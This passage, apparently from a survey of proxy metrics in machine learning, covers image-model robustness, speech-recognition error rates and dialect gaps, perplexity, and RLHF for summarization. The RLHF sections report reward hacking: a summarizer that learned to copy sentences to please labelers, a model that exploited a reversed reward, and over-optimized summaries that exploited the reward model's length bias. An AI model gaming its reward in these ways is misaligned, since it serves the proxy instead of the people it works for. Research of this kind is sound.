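Among copies of the model trained with different random seeds, accuracy varied over 20 times as much on pixelated pictures as on ordinary ones, and a copy's ImageNet score poorly predicted its accuracy on damaged pictures. Accuracy varied much less on ObjectNet, so the seed's effect depends on how the pictures change.

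The researchers found the same problem in other fields. They trained ten networks to detect eye disease from retinal photographs, again changing only random starting values. The networks' AUCs varied significantly more on photographs from a camera type absent from the training data. A similar test of skin-disease networks on different skin types gave weaker evidence, partly because some groups were small.

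The researchers also trained copies of BERT to judge how similar two sentences were, and measured whether each copy rated sentences like "a doctor is walking" as closer to a sentence about a man or a woman. The correlation between these gender associations and the actual share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the copies, although they all did about equally well on the ordinary test.

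If several models tie on the benchmark, developers can choose the one that works best with new cameras without losing any benchmark accuracy. But they have to know which differences matter and test for them. Otherwise, the random seed determines which model they get.

### Where ImageNet progress carried over

ImageNet accuracy is still informative despite these failures. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared accuracy on familiar and shifted data for a wide range of models and data sets. The two usually rose together in a nearly straight line once rescaled with Φ⁻¹, as in the formula above. Exceptions included some kinds of artificial image damage and a set of tissue slides from different hospitals.

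This is compatible with what D'Amour and colleagues found. Among 50 copies of the same network, ImageNet scores differ too little to predict much else. A gap of 20 points between an old network and a new one is a much better predictor.

ImageNet has also been useful as training data. Developers often take a network trained on ImageNet and train it further on a smaller collection of their own, which is called transfer. Kornblith, Shlens and Le tested transfer to other image collections in *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2019). According to Recht and colleagues, networks with higher ImageNet accuracy usually did better on the new task too, and the relationship was again roughly linear.

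Many of those collections were research benchmarks, often made up of photographs from the web. *Does Progress on ImageNet Transfer to Real-World Datasets?* (Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt, 2023) used six data sets collected for practical purposes, including pictures from wildlife cameras and retinal photographs. On several of them, networks with higher ImageNet accuracy did not consistently produce better results. ImageNet accuracy therefore seems to predict performance well on tasks that resemble ImageNet, but less reliably on specialized tasks.

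### Larger and more varied training data

In 2021, OpenAI introduced CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pictures from the internet and their accompanying text. To classify a picture, CLIP compares it with short descriptions such as "a photo of a dog" and chooses the closest match. OpenAI could therefore test it on ImageNet without training it on ImageNet's labelled examples.

CLIP and a ResNet trained on ImageNet both scored 76.2% on that benchmark. On ObjectNet, which shows objects from different angles and in different settings, CLIP scored 72.3% and the ResNet 32.6%. In a 2022 follow-up, Fang and colleagues varied the data and the training method separately, and concluded that CLIP's robustness came mainly from its more varied training images.

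D'Amour and colleagues also tested BiT, a larger network first trained on JFT-300M, a Google collection of about 300 million pictures. It scored 86.2% on ImageNet, 52.0% on ObjectNet and 55.5% on pixelated pictures, far above ResNet-50 on all three. Both the network and its training data were larger, so this comparison can't separate their effects. Some of the arbitrary variation remained. The standard deviation in accuracy across copies of BiT was 1.9 points on pictures with altered contrast, compared with 0.1 on ordinary ImageNet pictures.

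More data also doesn't automatically remove shortcuts. If nearly all photographs of cows show grass, a model trained on ten times as many similar photographs can still use the grass to identify cows. Adding variety helps more than adding similar examples, and how much variety is enough depends on where people intend to use the model.

### Robustness tests in 2025 and 2026

*From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of models that accept both pictures and text, warns that a model that does well on familiar material may do much worse on medical images, charts or photographs from unusual viewpoints. It also notes that benchmarks rarely vary the wording of their questions systematically, so a high score may depend on the exact prompt.

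*Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) reports that most robustness tests for these models still blur or otherwise damage the input, which mainly measures perception. The paper therefore adds meaningful distractions that could disrupt a model's reasoning even if it perceives the image clearly.

Some of the largest recent losses are in robotics. Vision-language-action models turn camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements, and LIBERO is a common benchmark for them. A harder version, LIBERO-Plus, changes seven things, including the camera's viewpoint, the lighting, the robot's starting position and the wording of the instruction (*LoopVLA*, 2026).

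*Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) trained several models only on the original LIBERO, then tested them under the visual changes. OpenVLA-OFT and UniVLA had higher success rates on the original benchmark than the paper's own method, DILL. Under the visual changes, their success rates fell by an average of 37.6 and 52.3 points, while DILL's fell by 12.5. When the camera viewpoint changed, DILL succeeded 68.4% of the time, while the models developed elsewhere all succeeded less than 11% of the time.

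Someone choosing by LIBERO score would therefore have rejected the model that performed best when the camera was moved. DILL's developers ran this comparison, so an independent test would be more convincing. OpenVLA-OFT also outperformed DILL when only the background or lighting changed, so the best choice depends on which conditions will vary in use.

*Do What You Say* (2025) likewise found that current robot models were far more vulnerable to major visual changes than to changes in wording. Its own system succeeded in more than 91% of trials when the instructions changed, but in only 45% under a severe visual change. A likely reason is that these models build on language models trained on a huge variety of text, while their robot demonstrations cover relatively few rooms and camera positions.

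## Word error rate and next-word prediction: crude measures that brought real progress

In speech recognition and language modelling, researchers optimized measures at least as crude as benchmark accuracy, and the systems became far more useful. Speech recognition was one of Sutton's examples of general methods beating hand-built knowledge. Neither measure takes meaning into account, so it isn't obvious why optimizing them worked.

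### Counting wrong words

Word error rate (WER) compares a recognizer's transcript with one that a person made. A program finds the smallest number of single-word changes that separate the two, and counts the words the recognizer replaced (S), dropped (D) and added (I). If the human transcript has N words, then

WER = (S + D + I) / N

Suppose a doctor says "please do not give the patient penicillin", which has seven words.

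| Transcript | Errors | WER |
|---|---|---|
| do not give the patient penicillin | 1 dropped | 14.3% |
| please do give the patient penicillin | 1 dropped | 14.3% |
| please don't give the patient penicillin | 1 replaced, 1 dropped | 28.6% |

Word error rate counts a dropped "please" and a dropped "not" as one error each, though losing "please" is harmless and losing "not" from a medical instruction could kill the patient. Writing "don't" for "do not" counts as two errors, even though the meaning is the same. Researchers can remove some of these false errors by standardizing both transcripts before scoring, but that doesn't make a missing "not" count more than a missing "please". Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, for example, replaced "gonna" with "going to" and deleted "um" and "uh".

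### The shared evaluations

DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, began with a measure closer to what people wanted than word error rate. According to kube-dojo's *The DARPA SUR Program*, an unsigned online history, the target set in 1971 was a system that handled about 1,000 words with less than 10% "semantic error", meaning interpretations that would cause the wrong action. Scoring semantic error requires a defined task, such as looking up documents, while word error rate requires only a recording and a transcript. That is probably one reason later evaluations counted words.

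In those evaluations, research groups ran their systems on the same recordings, and NIST scored them all the same way. A NIST chart reproduced in *History of DARPA speech recognition benchmark*, with a time axis starting in 1988, covers sentences read aloud, with vocabularies of 1,000 to 20,000 words, as well as spontaneous speech, conversations and broadcasts.

Error rates fell quickly on broadcasts. In a 1995 pilot with a radio business programme, the best system had a WER of 27%. *1998 Broadcast News Benchmark Test Results* (Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues, 1998) reports that the best result on broadcast news was 16.2% in 1997 and 13.5% in 1998. The recordings changed between tests, so these figures don't measure progress exactly. NIST's *ASR Metrics* puts the WER of human-made closed captions in another broadcast collection at 10.3%. Captions with that many "errors" can still be useful,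 perhaps because captioners shorten what people say.

A slide from ISIP, a speech research group, described a WER below 10% as acceptable but put error rates in real-world use at typically two to four times those in an evaluation. The research still led to products. AAAS's *Human Language Technology*, the abstract of a 2013 talk, traces Apple's Siri to federally funded research and credits the field's successes to probabilistic models, vast data collections and a decision to stop worrying about the hardest sentences.

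By 2026, speech recognizers made very few errors on clear, read speech. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models that anyone can download, and all nine had a WER between 1.5% and 3.5% on LibriSpeech, a standard set of recordings of such speech.

### What the average hid

Koenecke and colleagues tested five commercial recognizers, from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft, on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. They matched the recordings by length and by the speaker's age and gender, which left 2,141 clips from each group. The average WER was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers, and every system had a large gap. If a transcript with a WER above 50% is useless, the systems failed on 23% of the Black speakers' clips and 1.6% of the white speakers'.

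The white speakers all lived in California and the Black speakers in the eastern United States, so regional accents may explain part of the gap. But the recognizers made more errors on clips with more features of African American Vernacular English. In Rochester, New York, where the Black speakers used few such features, the median WER was 20%, close to the 15% and 18% for white speakers at the two Californian sites. The gap also remained when the researchers compared 206 short phrases with identical wording from Black and white speakers. The recognizers therefore seem to have had trouble with pronunciation and rhythm rather than vocabulary.

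A single average gives developers little reason to reduce the higher word error rate (WER) for Black speakers. Suppose 12% of the words in a test come from Black speakers and the rest from white speakers. Reducing white speakers' WER from 19% to 17% lowers the average by 1.76 points. Reducing Black speakers' WER from 35% to 21% lowers it by only 1.68 points.

The problem persists in newer systems. Ginjala and colleagues tested nine models on recordings of Americans reading from the same set of prompts, and Black speakers had the highest WER on every model. The most accurate model, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, had a WER of 8.45% for Black speakers and 2.79% for white speakers. The gap in percentage points is much smaller than in 2020 but the ratio is larger, though the two tests are too different to establish a trend. The best-known model, OpenAI's Whisper-large-v3, had no clear gap between Black and white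 speakers, but did worse on Indian accents than a much smaller version of Whisper.

Other recent work found accuracy gaps between groups of speakers. *Automatic Speech Recognition in Healthcare in the Post-LLM Era*, a review, cites a study of home healthcare in which an Amazon service had a median WER of 50% for Black patients and 33% for white patients. *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (2026) tested two commercial models that answer spoken questions. The models answered about 94% of questions correctly for General American voices, but 88% and 90% for Mandarin-accented voices.

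Developers can reduce gaps in word error rate between dialects once they measure them. *Improving Speech Recognition for African American English With Audio Classification* (2023) describes a program that picked out recordings of African American English for further training. This reduced one recognizer's errors on the dialect by a relative 7.7% and its disparity by a relative 38.9%. But word error rate doesn't measure how errors affect people. Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues reported in *I don't Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive* (2021) that recognition errors made African American users feel "othered".

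### Predicting the next word

Speech recognizers have traditionally combined an acoustic model, which relates sounds to words, with a language model, which estimates what word is likely to come next. To score a language model, a program shows it human-written text and records the probability the model gave each word before seeing that word. The cross-entropy loss is the average of −log p over all the words, where p is that probability. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss.

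If a model gives three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its loss is 1.39 and its perplexity is 4, which means it is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Lower is better for both measures.

Average perplexity can also hide problems. Koenecke and colleagues found that GPT-2, an OpenAI language model, had a perplexity of 45 on the Black speakers' transcripts and 55 on the white speakers'. GPT-2 handled some dialect grammar badly, with a perplexity of 305 for "he a pastor" compared with 67 for "he's a pastor". But the Black speakers in the sample used fewer different words, which made their speech easier to predict overall.

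Predicting the next word is harder than it sounds, because ordinary text contains a huge number of small tests. A model needs grammar to predict "are" after "the keys to the cabinet", geography to predict "Canberra" after "the capital of Australia is", and some arithmetic to predict "seven" after "she baked twelve rolls and gave away five, which left". Nobody has to write these tests or mark the answers, because the next word is already in the text.

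The loss gives rare skills very little weight, though, so a large gain in ability can barely change the score. Suppose one word in a thousand depends on arithmetic, and a model raises the probability it gives those words from 5% to 50%. Its loss on each of them falls by ln 10, or about 2.3, but its average loss over all words falls by only 0.0023.

OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, is the best-known evidence that lower loss brings other abilities. OpenAI trained the original model only to predict text, but it could translate, answer trivia questions and add numbers if the prompt contained a few examples. Its larger versions were better at predicting text and generally better at these tasks too. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, report that earlier studies of language models of different sizes typically found the same pattern. Those models differed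 in size as well as loss, so the correlation doesn't prove that the lower loss produced the abilities.

### Equal loss, different abilities

Liu and colleagues separated loss from other differences by generating artificial text from known rules, which let them calculate the lowest possible loss. Their models predicted hidden words within a sentence rather than the next word. The researchers trained a simple classifier on each model's internal representations to identify parts of the sentence's hidden structure.

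| Model | Loss (minimum 3.196) | Accuracy, task A | Accuracy, task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training designed to spoil other tasks | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Table of the correct probabilities | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The table of correct probabilities predicts perfectly but was the least useful for both tasks. Larger models also outperformed smaller ones with nearly the same loss, so part of the earlier correlation between loss and ability may be due to model size.

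Liu and colleagues attribute the differences partly to the training algorithm. They proved, under simplifying assumptions, that ordinary training tends to find "flat" solutions, where small changes to the model's parameters barely affect the loss. In their experiments, flatter models did better on the other tasks. If this also holds for real language models, their abilities come partly from a side effect of the training method that the loss doesn't measure.

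These differences were clearest when the loss was close to its minimum. Liu and colleagues noted in 2022 that training on real text could not yet get that close, so their results are weaker evidence about commercial models.

### The most probable text

In training, a model scores better when it assigns high probability to what people wrote. A program can also use these probabilities to generate text by searching for the passage with the highest probability. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues tried this with GPT-2 in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019). They generated 5,000 passages with each of several methods and compared them with human text.

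| Source of the text | Perplexity | Passages stuck in repetition |
|---|---|---|
| People | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Always taking the most probable next word | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Beam search | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| Drawing words at random from the model's probabilities | 22.73 | 0.22% |
| Nucleus sampling | 13.13 | 0.36% |

Beam search keeps several of the most probable partial texts at each step, here 16. Its output scored far better than human writing on perplexity. In one example with a wider search, it continued a story about unicorns by repeating the name of a Mexican university until the text ended. Each repetition of a phrase made the next one more probable. When the search kept 64 or more candidates, the model tended to produce no text.

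A better model would not necessarily solve this. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, although a typical sequence has about 40 tails. Even someone who knew the coin's exact probabilities would get a very odd sequence by searching for the most probable one. Holtzman and colleagues suspect that language is similar, because people avoid stating the obvious.

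Their alternative, nucleus sampling, draws each word at random from the smallest set of words whose probabilities total at least a chosen share, such as 95%. This avoids the repetition and the very unlikely words that make text from purely random sampling incoherent. On a measure that combines human ratings with the model's probabilities, nucleus sampling scored 0.97 and purely random sampling scored 0.67.

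Repetition has causes besides the search method. *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2019) found that even when a model was predicting the next word of human text, its top choice had already appeared in the previous 128 words 62% of the time, compared with 49% for the actual next word. *Repetition In Repetition Out* (2023) traced much of the problem to repetitive training data. *DharmaOCR* (2026), which covers models that read text from images, still warns against blaming the search method alone.

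Speech recognizers can now fail in the same way, because many generate their transcripts with a language model. Ginjala and colleagues found that Whisper-large-v3 added 495 words to 511 recordings of Indian-accented English, 43% of them in repetition loops. It transcribed one sentence about an officer called Boyd as "the 1st day of the 1st day of", over and over.

### Why the crude measures worked

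There are four plausible explanations, with uneven evidence. The best supported is that these scores were hard to improve without the skill that people wanted. BLEU gave thousands of scrambled versions of a translation the same score, but WER counts any departure from a single sequence of words as an error. When Whisper transcribed "perhaps you should just grow sea monkeys" as "perhaps we should just go and see what happens", the sentence was fluent but its WER was 86%.

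A language model can lower its expected loss on new text only by predicting better, because that loss equals the entropy of the text, which doesn't depend on the model, plus the KL divergence between the true probabilities and the model's. Holtzman and colleagues used the same model and the same probabilities, but once a program could choose the text as well as score it, repetition became an easy way to get a low perplexity.

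But a model can predict better without learning the intended skill. The pneumonia network, for example, predicted better on its own data by recognizing hospitals. Text may be varied enough that such shortcuts soon stop helping, and a model has to learn grammar and facts to improve further. This conjecture is reasonable, but neither the formula nor these experiments establish it.

Another explanation is that the systems started far from the best possible score. If a recognizer gets a quarter of the words wrong, almost any method that reduces the errors will make the transcript more useful. The evidence for this is indirect and comes from systems already close to that score. The nine recognizers that Ginjala and colleagues tested were all within two points of each other on LibriSpeech, but their ranking there was a poor predictor of their performance on Fair-Speech, the set of prompted sentences.

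| Model | LibriSpeech WER | Fair-Speech WER |
|---|---|---|
| Granite-Speech-2B | 1.53% | 8.99% |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 1.60% | 4.73% |
| Wav2Vec2-large | 1.79% | 32.15% |
| Whisper-large-v3 | 1.92% | 7.79% |
| Whisper-medium | 2.99% | 8.75% |

Granite-Speech-2B had the lowest WER of the nine models on LibriSpeech but came seventh on Fair-Speech. Wav2Vec2-large's developers had trained it on LibriSpeech, which probably explains much of its collapse on Fair-Speech. Experiments by Liu and colleagues suggest a similar problem in language models, since the loss was least informative near its minimum.

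The tests also changed over time, which may have kept researchers from fitting their systems to one kind of recording. NIST's *Rich Transcription Evaluation* lists tests from 2002 to 2009 that moved between broadcast news, telephone conversations and meetings, and added Mandarin and Arabic. Fresh recordings of the same kind may not have mattered much, since years of competition on the same ImageNet pictures still produced real gains on new pictures. New kinds of speech were probably more important, but nobody ran the same research programme with a fixed test for comparison. Language models needed new tests less, because they train on so much text that, as Liu and colleagues point out, the gap between their loss on training text and on new text is typically small.

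Finally, people checked the results by other means. *Measurements in Support of Research Accomplishments* (Pallett, Garofolo and Fiscus) describes how NIST extended its measurements beyond word error rate to finding information and tracking topics in broadcasts. *The TREC Spoken Document Retrieval Track* (Garofolo, Auzanne and Voorhees) reports on three years of tests in which systems had to search recorded speech. Developers of language models also tried their models on other tasks and read the text the models produced.

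These checks clearly helped people find faults, including the repetition in GPT-2's most probable text. They may also have sped up progress, but that is a guess. Some came very late, such as Koenecke and colleagues' comparison of Black and white speakers, which was published more than 30 years after the first results on NIST's chart.

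## Summaries trained on human comparisons

Human judges were a better guide to summary quality than ROUGE, but an RL training run may produce a million summaries or more, far too many for people to judge, so a program has to score them. Researchers can collect thousands of human judgments, train a reward model to predict how people would judge other summaries, and use its predictions as the proxy metric. Summarization is a good test of this idea because researchers tried both ROUGE and the learned metric on the same task.

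### A reward learned from 2,500 ratings

*Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (Böhm, Gao and colleagues, 2019) used an existing set of human ratings of 2,500 summaries from the CNN/Daily Mail data. The set covered 500 articles, each with four machine summaries and the reference summary. Five online workers had rated each summary.

ROUGE was poor at identifying the better of several summaries of the same article, which RL training depends on. One version, ROUGE-L, had a rank correlation of only 0.27 with the workers' ratings, and only 39% of the summaries it picked out as good were good by those ratings. For a reward model trained on the ratings, the figures were 0.51 and 56% on held-out summaries. The model used only the article and the summary, without a reference summary.

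Böhm and colleagues then replaced the ROUGE reward in Chen and Bansal's system with the learned reward. In that system, RL trains only the network that picks sentences. Three people rated the summaries of 20 articles from 1 to 3.

| Reward | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Average human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 40.9 | 38.5 | 1.75 |
| Learned from ratings | 39.2 | 37.5 | 2.20 |

Using the learned reward lowered ROUGE scores and raised human ratings, and the difference in ratings was statistically significant despite the small sample. But this was an easy test of the reward model, because RL could not change the wording. In a second system, which copies sentences from the article, the researchers added a hand-set bonus for choosing any of the first three sentences. That suggests the learned reward alone gave too little credit for choosing them.

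### A summarizer that learned to copy

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) used RL to fine-tune a whole language model, a 774-million-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-2. They used two data sets, CNN/Daily Mail and TL;DR. The second consists of Reddit posts with short summaries that the posters had added. Labelers hired through Scale AI saw four summaries at a time and picked the best. The researchers collected 60,000 such choices for each data set and kept retraining the reward model as the summarizer changed.

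The labelers preferred the resulting summaries to the human-written references 96% of the time on Reddit posts and 84% of the time on news. Ziegler and colleagues found this worrying. It happened because the model had become a "smart copier" that copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news. Lead-3, the baseline that copies the first three sentences, beat the model in 55% of comparisons on Reddit posts and 60% on news.

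Copying had advantages. The researchers told labelers to penalize information that wasn't in the text but didn't mention copying, and a copied sentence is usually true. When the researchers checked 30 summaries from each of the two data sets, 26 and 29 of the copying model's summaries were accurate, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained only to imitate the reference summaries.

Accuracy probably doesn't fully explain the labelers' preference for copied text, because they also strongly preferred it to summaries that people had written. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labelers were mainly checking whether a summary was copied, which is much quicker than judging whether it is good. The researchers agreed with each other on the best of four Reddit summaries about 60% of the time. They agreed with the labelers either 46% or 38% of the time (the paper gives both figures), and random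 guessing would have produced 25% agreement. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) acknowledges that the labelers' preferences "did not always match our own".

As intended, the reward model learned what the labelers chose, and the summarizer learned to produce it. The error was already in the labels, so a more accurate reward model would have rewarded copying just as much. ROUGE wouldn't have reliably corrected the error either. It ranked the copier below the imitation-trained model, but most of the latter's Reddit summaries that the researchers checked were inaccurate.

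### How RLHF works

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, also at OpenAI, tried again with larger models and closely supervised labelers. The task was to summarize a Reddit post in at most 48 tokens, which are words or parts of words. They began with a language model in the style of GPT-3 and trained it to imitate the Reddit users' own summaries. Then they applied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three steps:

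1. Labelers read a post and two summaries of it, and choose the better summary. The summaries come from several sources, including the current model, earlier models and the Reddit users.
2. A reward model learns to predict these choices.
3. RL trains the summarizer to produce summaries that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

The researchers could then collect another large batch of comparisons, including summaries from the new model, and repeat the process.

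In the second step, the reward model takes a post x and a summary y and gives a single number, r(x, y). If the labeler preferred y₁ to y₂, the loss on that comparison is

loss = −log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The σ term is the probability that the reward model assigns to the labeler's choice. Suppose the model scores one summary 1.2 and the other 0.2. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is 73%. The loss is 0.31 if the labeler chose the first and 1.31 if not, and training adjusts the model to reduce the average loss. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the loss, because it depends only on the differences between scores.

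In the third step, the summarizer is trained to maximize

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

where π(y|x) is the probability that the current summarizer gives to the summary, π₀(y|x) is the probability under the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over the summarizer's own outputs, the logarithm is the KL divergence from the starting model. The penalty discourages the summarizer from producing the same few outputs every time, and keeps it close to the kind of text on which the reward model was trained.

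Ziegler and colleagues had used the same penalty. Without it, a model they trained to continue stories cheerfully, using an automatic measure of sentiment, began to write "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". Their formula for the best possible model under the penalty multiplies the starting probability of each output by e^(r/β), where r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty, and rescales the results to add up to 1. They used a β of 0.1 for news, so if one summary's reward is 0.5 higher than another's, its probability relative to the other rises by a factor of about 150. For Reddit posts they used 0.03, which makes the factor about 17 million. The penalty therefore leaves a lot of room for optimization, and how much depends heavily on β.

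Staying close to ordinary text keeps a model's output fluent but doesn't make it good. In one of the 2019 story experiments, a coding error reversed the reward but still kept the model close to natural language. Labelers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so while the researchers slept, the model learned to write only sexually explicit text in fluent English.

### How much the summaries improved

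Labelers compared the new models' summaries with the Reddit users' own. They preferred the summaries of an RLHF model with 1.3 billion parameters 61% of the time. They preferred those of a model ten times larger, which had only learned to imitate the Reddit users, 43% of the time. If people's preferences are consistent, these percentages imply that the small model would win about two-thirds of direct comparisons with the large one.

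A larger RLHF model, with 6.7 billion parameters, did even better. In a separate evaluation, labelers gave the top overall score of 7 to 45% of its summaries, compared with 20% of those from an imitation-trained model of the same size and 23% of those written by Reddit users.

The RLHF models also wrote longer summaries, which can cover more of a post. To adjust for this, Stiennon and colleagues modeled labelers' choices using the source of each summary and the ratio of the two lengths, then estimated the preference at equal length. With this adjustment, the RLHF models' win rate against the references fell by about 5 percentage points. The 6.7-billion-parameter model still won about 65% of the time, so length explains only part of the improvement.

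How much of the gain came from RLHF itself is less clear. The imitation-trained models learned from whatever summaries Reddit users had written, while the RLHF models also learned from paid labelers with detailed instructions. For a fairer comparison, the researchers would have had to pay the labelers to write an equivalent set of good summaries for a model to imitate, which they couldn't afford. The results show that RLHF beat imitation of the available references, but leave open whether comparing summaries is a better use of a labeler's time than writing them.

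The improvement carried over to news articles. Without any training on news summaries, the 6.7-billion-parameter RLHF model did almost as well on CNN/Daily Mail articles as a model of the same size trained on that dataset's reference summaries, even though its summaries were much shorter. A system that had only learned the habits of Reddit summaries would probably have done worse.

### The reward model against ROUGE

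Stiennon and colleagues also tested how often various metrics picked the same summary as a labeler. On pairs of summaries from the imitation-trained models, ROUGE agreed with labelers about 57% of the time. On pairs from an RLHF model, this fell to about 50%, which is chance level. The reward model still agreed with labelers 62% of the time on those better summaries.

Some decline was to be expected, because good summaries are harder to tell apart. Two labelers agreed with each other on only 60.4% of the RLHF model's pairs. If all the pairs were equally difficult, each labeler would have picked the more popular summary about 73% of the time, and no metric could agree with individual labelers more often than that. On the same assumption, the reward model's 62% agreement with labelers means it picked the more popular summary in about 76% of pairs. ROUGE's 50% agreement was no better than random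 guessing.

ROUGE was an even worse target. In a best-of-n experiment, the researchers selected summaries by either ROUGE or a reward model. As n increased, quality under ROUGE peaked sooner and at a much lower level. Even an earlier reward model, trained on about three-quarters as much data, did better than ROUGE. ROUGE did worse even though it used the reference summary for each post, which the reward models were not given. Evidently, closer overlap with the wording of a reference written by one Reddit user didn't make a summary much better.

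The reward models were also sensitive to some changes that barely affect a word count. When the researchers reversed the roles of the people in a summary, the larger reward model scored the original higher 97.2% of the time and the smaller one 92.9%. Lin's example about the police and the gunman contains this kind of error.

### Where the reward model failed

To test how far they could optimize against a reward model, the researchers weakened the KL penalty in stages and asked labelers to compare the resulting summaries with the references. Light optimization improved the summaries. With further optimization, people liked them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually its predictions became anti-correlated with human preference. The experiment used an earlier reward model than the one used for the main results, so the turning point may not apply to the final version.

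The failure looked different from the one in 2017, when RL on ROUGE-L produced sentence fragments. The over-optimized summaries were long and badly written but still conveyed the rough gist of the posts. One summary, of a post about taking up gymnastics, began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby" and ended in a stream of swearing. This fits an extremal effect. The labelers had presumably compared few summaries like these, so the reward model had little basis for judging them.

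Stiennon and colleagues also exposed errors by having labelers improve summaries with small edits. They then checked whether the reward model scored the edited versions higher and whether a separate group of people preferred them. Overall, the larger reward model scored the edited version higher 82.8% of the time, close to the 84.1% of the time that people preferred it. But when the edit made the summary shorter, the figures were 62.6% for the reward model and 76.4% for people. A table in the same paper gives 66.0% and 76.2%, so the gap was between 10 and 14 points.

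This is the same bias as in Gao and colleagues' example of a reward model that overvalues long answers. The 48-token limit restricted how far the summarizer could exploit the bias, but not every task has a strict length limit.

Later researchers have continued to find the same problem. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) attributes it to spurious correlations in the training data and tests ways of training reward models to ignore length. *One Bias After Another* (2026) still found rank correlations of about 0.27 to 0.37 on its measure of length bias, in reward models whose developers had tried to remove that bias through training.

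### What the labels cost

ROUGE takes almost no computation once the references exist. Stiennon and colleagues needed thousands of hours of labelers' work for their training data, and RL on the 6.7-billion-parameter model took about 320 GPU-days. Researchers didn't have to pay for the references in the CNN/Daily Mail training data, because journalists had already written them for their readers. This weakens Böhm and colleagues' earlier argument that learned rewards were economical because 2,500 rated summaries are far fewer than the dataset's 287,000 articles with references.

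Supervising the labelers also took a lot of the researchers' time. After the copying problem in 2019, the researchers gave labelers detailed instructions, answered questions in a shared chat room, sent regular feedback and kept checking whether labelers' choices matched their own. Labelers then agreed with researchers on 77% of pairs, about as often as researchers agreed with each other (73%).

The 2020 data set had about 65,000 comparisons, little more than the 60,000 choices used for each 2019 model. Better labels may not fully explain the better results, because the models were also larger and RL started from a summarizer that had already learned to write in its own words. That starting point may have greatly reduced copying. In 2019, a model that had first learned to imitate reference summaries copied whole sentences 6% of the time on Reddit posts after RL, compared with 71% for the model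 that hadn't.

### Old errors and new ones

For short summaries of Reddit posts, the learned reward was clearly a better proxy metric than ROUGE. It fixed ROUGE's most basic fault, which was to judge every summary of a text by one person's wording. It could still distinguish good summaries from slightly better ones when ROUGE no longer could, and it could be optimized further before quality fell.

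But training on human comparisons also made the result depend on what labelers were told and how carefully they worked. With ROUGE, anyone can see why a summary scored well by looking for the matching words. A reward model has billions of parameters, and its developers had to design a test to discover that it gave longer summaries higher scores. They also had to choose how strongly to penalize changes in the summarizer's behavior, because the reward model is reliable only for summaries reasonably similar to the ones that people have compared.

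Human evaluation is a weaker check in RLHF, because the same group of labelers often supplies both the training data and the final evaluation. Ziegler and colleagues called this "perilous", because a model that exploits the labelers' habits will also do well in the evaluation. When Paulus and colleagues trained on ROUGE, by contrast, the people who rated the summaries had played no part in setting the reward, and their low readability ratings exposed the problem.

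## Translation metrics learned from human ratings

Translation researchers already had human judgments to train on, whereas Stiennon and colleagues collected new ones for summaries. For years, the organizers of WMT had asked people to score the competing systems' output and had published the scores. From about 2020, researchers used these scores to train metrics that predict how a person would rate a translation. Unlike BLEU, such a metric can give a high score to a good paraphrase. People rate a new set of translations in each year's competition, so WMT regularly shows whether people prefer the systems that score well on the metrics.

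### Learning to predict a rating

WMT's raters have used several methods, and *Remedy* (2025) describes the main ones. In direct assessment, online workers give each translation a single score from 0 to 100. Under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), professional translators mark each error, and a formula turns the marks into a score, generally −1 for a minor error and −5 for a major one. Three well-known metrics learn from such scores:

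- BLEURT, from Google, compares a translation with a reference. Its developers started with the language model BERT and trained it on millions of Wikipedia sentences paired with altered copies, using automatic scores such as BLEU as labels. Then they trained it on WMT ratings.
- COMET, from the translation company Unbabel, reads the source sentence as well as the translation and the reference. A multilingual language model turns each text into a list of numbers, and a small network predicts the rating from the three lists.
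- MetricX, also from Google, uses a larger language model that its developers trained first on direct assessments and then on MQM scores. It predicts the severity of a translation's errors, so lower is better.

The 2022 version of COMET learned mostly from direct assessments collected between 2017 and 2019, according to Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*. A related metric, CometKiwi, learned from the same data but needs no reference translation. Scoring without a reference, which researchers call quality estimation, lets a system check its translation of a text that nobody has translated.

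The 2022 WMT evaluation of metrics compared three learned metrics, COMET, BLEURT and MetricX, with BLEU. For each pair of translation systems, it checked whether a metric gave the higher score to the system that professional translators rated higher. BLEU agreed with the translators on 70.8% of pairs, COMET on 83.9%, BLEURT on 84.7% and the largest MetricX model on 85.0%. The best learned metric therefore disagreed with the translators about half as often as BLEU did.

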